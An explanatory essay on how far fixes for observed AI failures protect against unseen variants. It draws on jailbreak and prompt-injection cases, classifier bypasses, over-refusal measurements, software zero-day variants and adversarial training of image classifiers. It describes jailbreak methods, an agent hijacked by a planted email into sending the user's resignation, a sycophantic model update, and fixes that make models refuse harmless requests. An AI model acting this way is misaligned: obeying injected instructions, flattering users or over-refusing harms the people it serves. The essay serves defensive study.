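# How far fixes trained on a few observed AI failures protect against unseen variants

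## What a fix is and how far it can reach

Developers of AI systems discover many failures only after release. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users or give out instructions it should have withheld. An agent, which is a language model that can act by clicking, running code or sending email, might follow a command that a stranger planted in a web page. A *fix* is a change that somebody makes to a model, a filter or a program in response to observed failures. When the observed failure goes away, nobody yet knows how much the fix protects against *variants*, which are failures that share a method, a cause or a behaviour with the observed one but are not identical to it.

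Programmers have dealt with the question of how far a fix reaches for decades, but it is harder to answer for language models because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. A programmer who finds a faulty line can correct it and work out which other inputs pass through it. A language model's answers depend on billions of numerical weights set by training, and its developers usually cannot identify which weights produced a given answer. They therefore fix failures by training the model on examples, and then have to test it to find out what it learned.

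Many of the best-studied failures are *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, lists common types, including role-play, coded or translated requests, and conversations that start innocently and drift toward the forbidden topic. Researchers usually score a defence by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result.

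### Where developers make the repair

The most thorough option is to train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model ideal responses, written by people or other models, and adjusts the weights so that it produces similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. *Adversarial training* means training a system on inputs made or chosen to make it fail, paired with the correct answers. Developers often do this before release, as Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response*; a repair after release has to work from whatever attacks have already succeeded.

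A developer can also leave the model unchanged and retrain its *guard classifier*, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a hurried repair of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its classifiers normally block, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic regards the original bypass as minor, partly because every weaker model it tried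 could write the same demonstration.

Changing an instruction or a rule is quicker than either kind of training. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In April 2025 an update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A rule can be cruder than a system prompt, such as a filter that rejects any message matching a certain pattern of characters.

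Developers can combine these methods. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes defending a browser agent against instructions hidden in the pages and emails it reads. In one test, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI responded to a new class of such attacks with an adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it places in the model's context.

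### Three levels of fix

We can't tell much about how far a repair reaches from where a developer makes it. In a hypothetical case, a public library runs an assistant that can look up loan records but must not tell one member what another has borrowed. A user asks for a short story in which a librarian reads out the loan record of the user's neighbour, and the assistant writes it with the real titles.

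An *instance-level* fix blocks that exact text. It takes minutes and barely affects honest users, but it fails if someone changes the librarian in the text to a postman. Anyone can check that the library has achieved this kind of fix by sending the same text again.

For a *technique-level* fix, the library's developers collect or generate a few hundred requests that wrap a private record in fiction (plays, letters, film scripts) and train the model or its guard classifier to refuse them. They now have to pay for examples, a training run and new tests. The assistant may also refuse some honest users, such as a member who wants a story set in a library. Adding harmless fiction requests, paired with normal answers, to the training set should reduce these refusals. This fix also needs stronger evidence that it works. The assistant should refuse requests that use new fictional disguises, written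 by someone who has not seen the training set.

A *disposition-level* fix targets the tendency that made fiction work. Perhaps the assistant judges a request by what it looks like rather than by what the answer would give away. If so, methods that involve no story would also work, such as asking in another language, falsely claiming to be the neighbour's daughter, or asking a long string of yes-or-no questions. Training that changed the tendency should block all of these. But somebody has to diagnose the tendency correctly first, and training this broad may alter behaviour that nobody complained about. Evidence for this kind of fix is also the hardest to get. Failures must become less common with methods that the training never covered, and even then the change in tendency is inferred from behaviour. Software engineers make a similar distinction between rejecting the input that crashed a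 program and correcting the fault that caused the crash.

These names describe what a fix is meant to achieve, and it may well fail to achieve it. Training on several hundred fictional requests might only teach the assistant to be suspicious of the word "story". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in Anthropic's own models. Training on scenarios that resembled a test for unethical behaviour improved the models' results on that test but not on separate automated audits. They still consider such direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak, but object to using it when the observed failure is an example of a wider problem.

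Broader fixes usually bring *over-refusal*, the blocking of harmless requests. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how much over-refusal individual fixes cause on prompts similar to the one being fixed. They assembled 400 confirmed jailbreak failures, 50 from each of eight openly available models. For each failing prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants by paraphrasing it, translating it, or changing its punctuation, capitals or spelling. They also added ten similar but harmless prompts, five that copied the structure of the original request and five that reused its alarming words. They then tested four versions of activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals toward refusal while it runs, without changing its weights.

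Two fixes can raise refusals of harmful prompts about equally but differ greatly in how many harmless prompts the model still answers. Without a fix, Google's small Gemma 4B model refused 18% of the harmful set (the original prompts and their variants) and answered 99% of the harmless neighbours. AST, a method that pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt, raised refusals of the harmful set to 87% but cut answers to the harmless neighbours to 28%. With AdaSteer, which adjusts the push according to a signal of harmfulness, the model refused 88% of the harmful set and still answered 87% of the harmless neighbours.

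A general exam may not reveal that a fix makes a model refuse more harmless requests. On Meta's Llama 8B, Canesse and colleagues found that a third method, CAST, lowered the score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, by 0.07 points, but lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered by 26.3 points. Their harmful variants, however, stay close to the original requests. A model that refuses a respelled or translated version of a request has generalised beyond the instance level, but it may still comply when someone uses a quite different technique.

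### How much of the protection carries over

*Fix transfer* is how much a fix reduces failures on variants it was not trained on. Suppose the library tries its technique-level fix on two sets of attempts. One set uses fictional disguises like those in training, and the second uses other disguises that the training left out. Before the fix, 40% of the attempts in each set succeed.

| Attempts | Success before | Success after | Cut | Average tries per success, before → after |
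|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen kind | 40% | 2% | 95% | 2.5 → 50 |
| Unseen variants | 40% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 → 5 |

The cut is the percentage by which the fix lowers the failure rate. Dividing the 50% cut on unseen variants by the 95% cut on the seen kind gives 0.53, so about half of the protection carries over.

That ratio is useful, but it can make a weak fix look strong. A fix that cuts the seen kind of failure by 10% and variants by 9% has a transfer of 90% but protects almost nobody, so both cuts should be reported beside the ratio. Percentages also make large differences look small. The fix in the table made the seen kind twenty times rarer but only halved the variants, so an attacker who switches to a variant needs five tries on average instead of two or three. The rate before the fix matters as much as the rate after it, because a fix cannot lower the success rate of a disguise that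 never worked. In Canesse and colleagues' main comparison, the four models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful set before any repair, even though the set consisted of prompts those same models had failed on and close variants of those prompts.

The number also depends on who chose the variants, and when. A *repeat test* runs the observed failures again, so it can show that the developer has fixed those failures but not that the fix transfers to variants. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is close to a repeat test result because it refers to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no such figure for variants, though it says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

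A *held-out test* uses failures that the developers kept out of training and chose before anyone examined the repaired system. Peng and colleagues used new attacks based on each strategy the defence had observed, as well as attacks based on altered versions of those strategies. They also counted refusals of harmless queries. Because the list of failures doesn't change, developers can use it to test different fixes, but it includes only failures its compilers thought of. The test can also become less useful if developers train on similar scenarios, which Kutasov and colleagues warn makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

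In an *adaptive test*, someone searches for new failures in the repaired system. OpenAI automated this search for its browser agent by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write hidden instructions that attack the agent. The attacking model drafts an attack, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the draft, repeating the process several times before committing to a final version. It produced strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's own human testing nor in outside reports. This is the most demanding of the tests, but if one searcher finds no failures within its budget, a better-funded one still might.

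### Two measures of what remains

One can judge a fix by how often the system still fails in ordinary use, and by how much effort a determined searcher needs to find a single remaining failure, counted in tries, hours or money. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

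The failure rate and the search effort need not improve together. Suppose that 100 tricks look worth trying against a chatbot and five of them work. One of the five has spread on a forum and accounts for 950 of last week's 1,000 failures, and the other four account for the remaining 50. If the developer blocks the popular trick completely and people otherwise carry on as before, failures fall to 50 a week, a cut of 95%.

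A searcher who has never visited the forum might try the 100 tricks in random order. If *k* of *N* tricks work, the average number of tries up to and including the first success is (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). The fix raises this average from 101/6, or about 17, to 101/5, or about 20. It cuts ordinary failures by a factor of twenty but makes this search a fifth longer.

For a forum reader the change is larger, from one try to about 20. Most misuse may well come from people who copy, so removing the shortcut has some value. But the protection lasts only until somebody posts one of the other four tricks. Then the failure rate in ordinary use rises again. A low success rate per attempt is also not enough to prevent misuse when it is easy to try many times. At the 2% in the table, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

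Developers increasingly state their aims in terms of how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to keep making attacks harder. Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks partly by how much skilled work it takes to turn one into an attack and how easily an outsider could obtain it. Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

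Whether a developer can tolerate failures that are easy to find depends on how much harm one failure does. A failure is *low-stakes* if no single occurrence does much harm, so only the average over a long period matters and the developer has time to retrain. A failure is *high-stakes* if its first occurrence does serious, irreversible harm, so a fix made in response comes too late. For misuse, Peng and colleagues suggest considering whether the attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken system or can do the damage with a handful.

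## Patched software bugs that came back as variants

For some software repairs, public records show what attackers did next. The most useful records concern *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, though these totals cover only detected and disclosed attacks.

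A zero-day should be hard to develop, because the attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain access. This is much easier if the flaw is a near copy of one that the maker has already patched.

### How Project Zero judged a variant

Maddie Stone, a member of Google's Project Zero security research team, judged 6 of the 24 exploited zero-days detected in 2020 to be closely related to publicly disclosed flaws (*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*). For some of them, the attacker had to change only a line or two of code to get a working exploit again.

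Her clearest case is the old JScript engine in Internet Explorer. The engine frees memory that a script has finished with, but it failed to track certain variables and freed memory still in use. Between December 2018 and January 2020, the same attacker exploited this kind of mistake four times, changing only which variables the engine failed to track or which function triggered the error. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw did not stop the demonstration code for that flaw.

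Two other cases are more debatable. A Safari flaw resembled one reported six years earlier in Microsoft's version of font software that Apple and Microsoft had each copied from Adobe more than 20 years before. Stone counts it as a variant but isn't sure anyone would have expected Apple to pick up the patch. She also doubts that anyone exploited the Firefox flaw on her list. Leaving out both cases would cut the share of variants from 25% to a little under a fifth.

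The share was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) found at least 9 of the 18 zero-days disclosed by 15 June were variants of previously patched flaws, and 4 of those 9 were variants of zero-days that attackers had exploited in 2021. She thought more comprehensive patching and better regression tests, which check that old bugs have not returned, could have prevented at least half of the 18. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) counted 17 variants among the full year's 41 zero-days, or 41%. More than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of ones exploited in 2020 or 2021.

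### Three ways a patch failed

Stone calls a patch *correct* if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and *comprehensive* if it applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs. Many patches are neither, because the developer blocks only the route that the demonstration exploit took through the code, which is the software equivalent of an instance-level fix.

In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in win32k, a core Windows component that handles windows and graphics. Microsoft blocked the sequence of steps used in the demonstration exploit but left the underlying fault in place, and in 2022 attackers reached it by a different sequence. A patch to Chrome's JavaScript engine was also incomplete. The engine mishandled a loop whose counter stopped being a number, so the developers added a check for that case. They assumed that the counter changes by the same amount on every pass, but a script can alter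 the amount halfway through. An attacker needed to change only a couple of lines to make the exploit work again. Chrome's developers then wrote a more cautious patch, which introduced another security flaw.

A developer can also look in the right place but misdiagnose the fault. IOMobileFrameBuffer, the part of iOS that manages memory for the screen, had a buffer overflow, meaning it could write more data than the reserved memory would hold. Apple's patch checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum. A test for "less than 100", for example, accepts −5, and a program that then uses −5 as a length or a position may write somewhere it should not. The demonstration had used a number that was too big, so a check for big numbers would have looked like a complete repair. Attackers exploited the variant within about a year.

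In WebKit, the engine behind Safari, the original patch was good, but somebody later undid it. The bug let a script make WebKit discard data about the user's browsing history and then keep using it. Programs often prevent this by counting how many of their parts still use the data and discarding it only when the count reaches zero. In 2013 the developers changed the code so that every route to the faulty operation added to the count, including one that nobody had shown could trigger the bug. They also wrote a test and explained the change in detail.

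Three years later, during a large code cleanup, a developer changed the type of one argument, and one route stopped adding to the count. The update containing that change touched 95 files, and Stone (2022) thinks it unrealistic to expect reviewers to have understood the security effect of every line. The flaw then stayed in WebKit for five years, until Apple fixed it in January 2022 as an exploited zero-day. When Stone ran the 2013 test on the vulnerable version, it did not crash, because the test used the route from the original report, which other protections added in 2013 still covered. A regression test can therefore pass for years while attackers can still reach the same flaw by another route.

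### The SharePoint patches of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation, and many customers run it on their own servers. According to the security company Rapid7, a team from Viettel Cyber Security combined two SharePoint flaws at a hacking contest in May 2025. One flaw let an outsider skip the login, and the other let them run their own code on the server. Microsoft released patches on 8 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that attackers were apparently trying to exploit the two flaws as early as 7 July. Attacks became widespread on 18 July, and two days later Microsoft began releasing a second set of patches.

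Kaspersky's *ToolShell* explains why Microsoft's first SharePoint patch could be bypassed. SharePoint waived its login check for requests that claimed to come from the sign-out page. The first patch refused such requests if they asked for the page used in the attack, but Kaspersky's analysts got past it by adding a single character to the address. The second patch allowed such requests only for a list of pages that a visitor may legitimately request when signing out. A blocklist like the first patch fails if its author overlooks one way of writing a bad request. An allowlist like the second avoids this problem because its author only has to list the good requests, although forgetting one will block legitimate users.

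The first repair for the flaw that let attackers run code was even weaker. Microsoft's update included instructions to mark one vulnerable component as unsafe, but they took effect only if an administrator ran a configuration tool by hand, and Microsoft's guidance for the flaw did not mention this. Customers could therefore install the patch and remain exposed. The second update corrected the code that inspects incoming data, which also stopped attackers from reaching the same fault through other components. Kaspersky adds that the exploit is almost identical to one for a 2020 SharePoint flaw. The main difference is that the attackers put the dangerous object inside a list, where the inspection missed it. On this reading, the second patch of July 2025 also completed a repair Microsoft had begun five years earlier.

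The number of attackers who used the bypasses is less certain. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) describes active attacks on vulnerabilities "partially addressed" by the first update. *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes both bypasses as not actively exploited, yet records that CISA added one of them to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on 20 July. Kaspersky's test establishes that the whole attack still worked on a server with the first update installed, but not how many of the victims had installed that update.

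### Looking for the next variant

Stone recommends several kinds of analysis after an attack, and a Windows printing flaw shows how they fit together. The flaw was in splwow64, a program that helps older applications print and runs with more privileges than Internet Explorer. Attackers who had taken over Internet Explorer could send splwow64 a message that let them choose what it copied in memory and where the copy went.

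*Root cause analysis* identifies the fault the exploit depends on and, if possible, how it got into the code. Here the fault was that splwow64 trusted memory addresses supplied by a less privileged program. Root cause analysis has to come first because the analyst can't search for similar bugs without knowing what they would have in common.

In *variant analysis*, the analyst starts from a known bug, looks for the same pattern elsewhere, audits the rest of the component, and asks why the automated testing tools missed the bug. The splwow64 flaw exploited in 2020 was a very close variant of one that attackers had already exploited. Both flaws reached the copying operation, but through different message types.

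*Patch analysis* compares the proposed patch with the bug's root cause. In June 2020 Microsoft replaced the raw addresses in the messages with offsets (distances from a starting point). An attacker could still request the same copy by using offsets. Microsoft received a working demonstration of this in September and released a more complete patch in January 2021, which checks that every copy stays within the message's own memory. Stone would like vendors to show planned patches to whoever reported the bug, so that such mistakes are found before release.

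She also recommends studying the exploitation method, which vendors less often try to block. The JScript attacker used the same method with all four flaws, so each new flaw could be used in an existing attack. If Microsoft had made the method useless, the attacker would have needed a new method as well as a new flaw.

Users have to wait while a vendor prepares a patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, describes the usual stages as triage, development, testing and delivery. She says testing checks that the patch removes the vulnerability and that the software still works. A vendor can do both checks properly without looking for variants of the bug.

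### What AI tools contribute

AI tools could make it much cheaper to search for variants, which would help whichever side searches first, attackers or developers. A patch shows attackers where a bug was and how the developer understood it. In ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026), Oren Yomtov of the security company Terra Security says that looking just outside the changed lines is the "cheapest form of bug hunting". He believes attackers are putting a growing share of their effort and AI spending into it.

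Terra's figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that needed a further fix within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3% in a few months, with the jump after March 2026. Several AI models built for security work were announced that spring, but their makers released them later and only to approved partners, and Terra does not directly attribute the rise to AI. The figure also counts only reported failures. If more people and AI tools are reading patches, reports will go up even if the patches are no worse.

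In June 2026 the manufacturer Zyxel patched a flaw in its GS1900 network switches, and the US government later listed that flaw as exploited. The security company Binarly then obtained the attackers' exploit and ran it on all ten firmware releases that contained the patch. The exploit worked on every one because it relied on a different bug in the same program, according to Help Net Security's *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)* (2026). Attackers targeted 996 switches, according to Mascellino's *Zyxel Switch Patch Missed Flaw Behind Wave of Attacks* (2026). Binarly believes that a language model wrote the exploit, and its own researchers used language models to set up simulated switches for the test. Zyxel fixed the second bug in October.

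Google has separately identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced. Charrier and colleagues expect AI agents to find unknown flaws and help patch them before anyone exploits them. So far, there is better evidence that AI helps write exploits and check patches than that it finds variants of fixed bugs, and none of these accounts reports how many such variants AI has found.

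### How far the comparison with AI goes

Stone's headline figure of 50% is the share of zero-days exploited by attackers that resemble an earlier bug, so it doesn't measure how often patches fail. Measuring that would require starting with a set of patched bugs and counting how many came back as variants. From her numbers, a rough estimate is about 6%. Google counted 69 exploited zero-days in 2021, and variants of four of them had turned up in attacks by mid-June 2022.

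The 6% is a minimum because it leaves out attacks that nobody detected and variants that appeared later. Terra's 2.3% is closer to a failure rate per patch, but it covers a different population over only 90 days. Terra also found that patches for bugs known to be exploited were four times as likely to be reported broken as patches for other bugs from the same vendors, probably because more researchers examine them. None of these figures measures how well patches protect against variants. That would also require knowing how many attempted variants the patches stopped, and counts of successful zero-days leave out blocked attempts.

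The ways software patches fail are a better guide to AI fixes than how often they fail. A chatbot fix, like a software patch, can block the demonstrated attack and leave other routes open, and users have repeatedly found ways around the blocks on known jailbreaks. As in variant analysis, developers can generate variants of an attack and train on those as well.

Root cause analysis is much harder to apply to language models. Stone could trace the WebKit flaw to one argument in one function and identify the month it returned. A language model's failure can't be traced to a line of code in this way, so developers have to guess at the tendency behind it and train against that. If later training weakens the fix, as a code cleanup did in WebKit, the developers will have a record of that training but no changed line of code to explain why the failure returned.

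The comparison with software patches is too pessimistic in one respect, because training can affect cases beyond its examples. A conventional check does only what its author wrote, so a rule about one type of printer message does nothing about another. But a model trained to refuse certain requests may also refuse requests its developers never thought of, including some it should answer.

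## Image classifiers trained against one kind of distortion

Image classifiers allow researchers to measure much more exactly how far training generalizes beyond its examples. Researchers define one type of distortion with a formula, train a classifier against it, and test the classifier on types left out of training. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2022 and used models that are tiny by current standards.

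An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, usually a small one, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. A person would still label the changed image correctly.

### What the attacker may change

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Researchers define a perturbation type by what the attacker may do to the image and cap its strength at a limit called ε. Kang, Sun and colleagues used five types in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019).

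| Type | What the attacker changes | What must stay at or below ε |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Any or all brightness values | The largest change to any single value |
| L2 | Any or all brightness values | The square root of the sum of the squared changes |
| L1 | Any or all brightness values | The sum of the changes, ignoring their signs |
| JPEG | The coefficients that JPEG compression stores in place of pixels | The largest change to any single coefficient |
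| Elastic | The position of each pixel, so that the image warps | The largest entry in a grid of shifts, which the attack then smooths |

The first three types differ in how much the attacker can concentrate the changes in a few values. At Kang and colleagues' highest L∞ limit, 32, the attacker may change every value by up to 32. Their highest L1 limit, 612,000, allows a change of about 4 to every value, or a switch from darkest to brightest in 2,400 values. L2 falls in between because it squares each change, which makes large changes count disproportionately. Its highest limit, 4,800, allows a change of about 12 to every value, or a switch from darkest to brightest in about 350.

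Adversarial training against one type has a standard objective:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of *loss*(*f*(*x′*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and *θ* its weights. *S*(*x*) is the set of all altered images that the chosen type and limit of distortion allow. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the classifier most wrong. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm.

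Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate the solution with *projected gradient descent*. The attack moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest, brings it back within the limit if the step went too far, and repeats. The objective doesn't reward resistance to changes outside *S*(*x*), so any protection against them is a by-product.

### Thirty-two attacks on classifiers trained against one type

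Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained each model against one type of distortion at one maximum strength, then tested it on six or seven strengths of every type, 32 attacks in all. In each attack, the attacker picked one of the 99 wrong labels at random and tried to make the model give it.

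Training against elastic warping gave the least protection against other distortions. Training against strong warping (a limit of 4 or more) generally raised accuracy on strong warping but lowered it on every other type of distortion, much as Chrome's second patch introduced a new flaw.

L2 training transferred somewhat better than L∞ training, although L∞ was more popular. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. This held at every strength where L∞ training helped at all, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers matched the strengths of the two types.

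Strengths are hard to match across distortion types because the types have different units, and no formula converts an amount of warping into an amount of brightness change. A tester who picks one strength for each type can unintentionally make transfer look good or bad. Kang and colleagues cut their ranges unevenly to demonstrate this, and the L1 and elastic attacks then looked stronger than they do in the full results. Testing at a single strength would also have hidden the harm from elastic training, which shows up only across a range. Kang and colleagues recommend starting at a strength where a specially trained model loses almost no accuracy and ending at one where even that model fails badly or people become confused.

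### A benchmark of attacks kept out of training

The same group then built a held-out test called ImageNet-UA, described in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Its six attacks are L1, JPEG, elastic warping, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise. The researchers ask developers not to train on any of them. To score a classifier on one attack, they add up its accuracy at six attack strengths, divide by the total for models trained specifically against that attack, and multiply by 100. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as those models.

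Without adversarial training, a ResNet-50 averaged 14.0 on the six held-out attacks. The best L2-trained model averaged 50.7 and improved substantially on every attack except fog. On L2 attacks, training raised the score from 17.2 to 88.5. L2 training closed about 86% of the gap to the specialists on L2 attacks and about half that share, 43%, on the held-out attacks. This is better transfer than one would expect from the elastic experiment, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

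Stronger training against L∞ eventually reduced protection against everything else.

| L∞ training strength | Score on L∞ attacks | Average on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have chosen strength 16 over strength 4 and got a model that did worse against unforeseen attacks. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice the compute of L2 training but raised the average on held-out attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

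### Why protection against two types can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh argue in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that some of this failure may come from the task itself. They prove this for an artificial task with one strong clue and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1, and the strong clue usually equals the label. Each weak clue is random noise with a slight lean toward the label. With 10,000 weak clues that each lean by 0.03 and have a standard deviation of 1, any single weak clue is nearly useless, but the sign of their sum gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

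An L∞ attacker who may shift every clue by 0.06 can reverse the lean of all the weak clues but cannot turn the strong clue from +1 to −1. An L1 attacker whose shifts may total 2 across all clues can flip the strong clue but hardly changes the sum of the weak ones, which is typically around 300. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the L∞ attacker but not the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak clues.

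Combining the clues doesn't help. Suppose the strong clue points to +1 and the weak clues lean toward −1. The label may be +1 and an L∞ attacker reversed the weak clues, or it may be −1 and an L1 attacker flipped the strong clue. The data look exactly the same in both cases, so any classifier must have an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, no better than always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts of the image.

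Real photographs contain many more clues than this, and the researchers caution that their proof does not necessarily make the conflict unavoidable in practice. In their experiments, they found a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained only on L∞ changes was 71.0% accurate against them. When the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 for each image, its accuracy was 16.4%. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised that to 61.1%. A model that matched the L∞-only and L1-only classifiers, each against the attack it was trained on, could at best have reached 66.2%, so training on both types recovered most of the protection.

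Attackers can also combine types of distortion. A classifier trained on L∞ changes and on rotations and shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one type. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both, even though the training had covered each type. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same combination lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

A model trained on MNIST against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together seemed to resist all three, but it had partly learned to defeat one method of searching for attacks, projected gradient descent. The model ignored any brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in MNIST images are completely black, so a small change to one had no effect and left projected gradient descent with no gradient to follow. Under attacks that don't use gradients, accuracy against the three types fell to about 52%.

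### What transfer would require

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) studied when training a classifier against one set of image changes should also protect it against a larger set that includes the first. They define *variation* as how far apart an attacker can push the classifier's internal descriptions of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images. They prove that the extra loss on the larger set is at most a constant times the variation across the larger set.

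The developer doesn't know the larger set, so cannot measure variation on it. The bound is useful only if a second condition holds: any classifier whose description is stable under the trained changes must also be fairly stable under the unseen ones. This condition fails completely for a classifier trained only on unaltered images, because its description is perfectly stable across the training set however much an attacker could change it. Dai and colleagues prove that the condition holds between L-type limits for a simple class of linear models. They don't know whether it holds for neural networks in general, though measurements on several hundred saved models were consistent with it. Those measurements covered only L∞ and L2 changes.

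The theory suggests penalising variation during training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L2 changes, the penalty raised accuracy against a warping attack from 0.8% to 34.4%. Accuracy against an attacker who could choose among all the types tested rose only from 0.3% to 11.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Dai and colleagues note that the bound can be loose and may predict actual losses poorly.

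### Training on whatever people cannot see

Researchers responded to these failures mainly by no longer training against one formula at a time. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) set out to train against every change too subtle for people to notice. They kept the min-max objective but defined *S*(*x*) with LPIPS, a measure of how differently a neural network responds internally to two images. To check LPIPS against human judgment, they showed people pairs of original and altered images and asked whether the two were the same. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the answers.

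Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method, *perceptual adversarial training*, on images from 100 ImageNet classes against L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which it had used in training. In the table, an image counts as correct under "any of the five" only if the classifier resists all five attacks on it. The last column gives results for an attack they designed to search directly for changes that are small as measured by LPIPS.

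| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, any of the five | Accuracy, LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

It's debatable whether this counts as transfer. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the perceptual attack is the strongest of those tested and contains a large portion of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues' own data support this, since almost every image vulnerable to L2 or warping attacks was also vulnerable to their LPIPS attack. The improvement seems to come mostly from choosing a category wide enough to include attacks nobody had listed. That still helps a defender, but it gives no reason to expect protection against attacks outside the category, such as a conspicuous sticker placed on part of an image.

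The perceptual model's broader protection also came with somewhat weaker protection against each type. It was 45.0% accurate against L∞ attacks and 51.3% against warping, compared with 55.7% and 65.3% for the models trained specifically on those types. It was still weak within its own category, as the last column of the table shows. Adding Dai and colleagues' variation penalty to a CIFAR-10 version of the method raised accuracy against the LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy against four better-known types together rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

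### Unforeseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) still describe adversarial training as generalising poorly to unseen attacks. They propose that defenders accept weaker protection for a limited period after a new attack appears, then retrain quickly, in repeated rounds like those the developers of a Go program went through. Retraining on the new attack alone tends to erode protection against the old ones. Dai and colleagues prove a version of the earlier bound that doesn't need the new attack to include the old one, and use it to design a penalty that limits how far an attack can move the classifier's outputs. In one sequence of three attacks, the penalty improved accuracy against the worst of the three by 5.48 percentage points.

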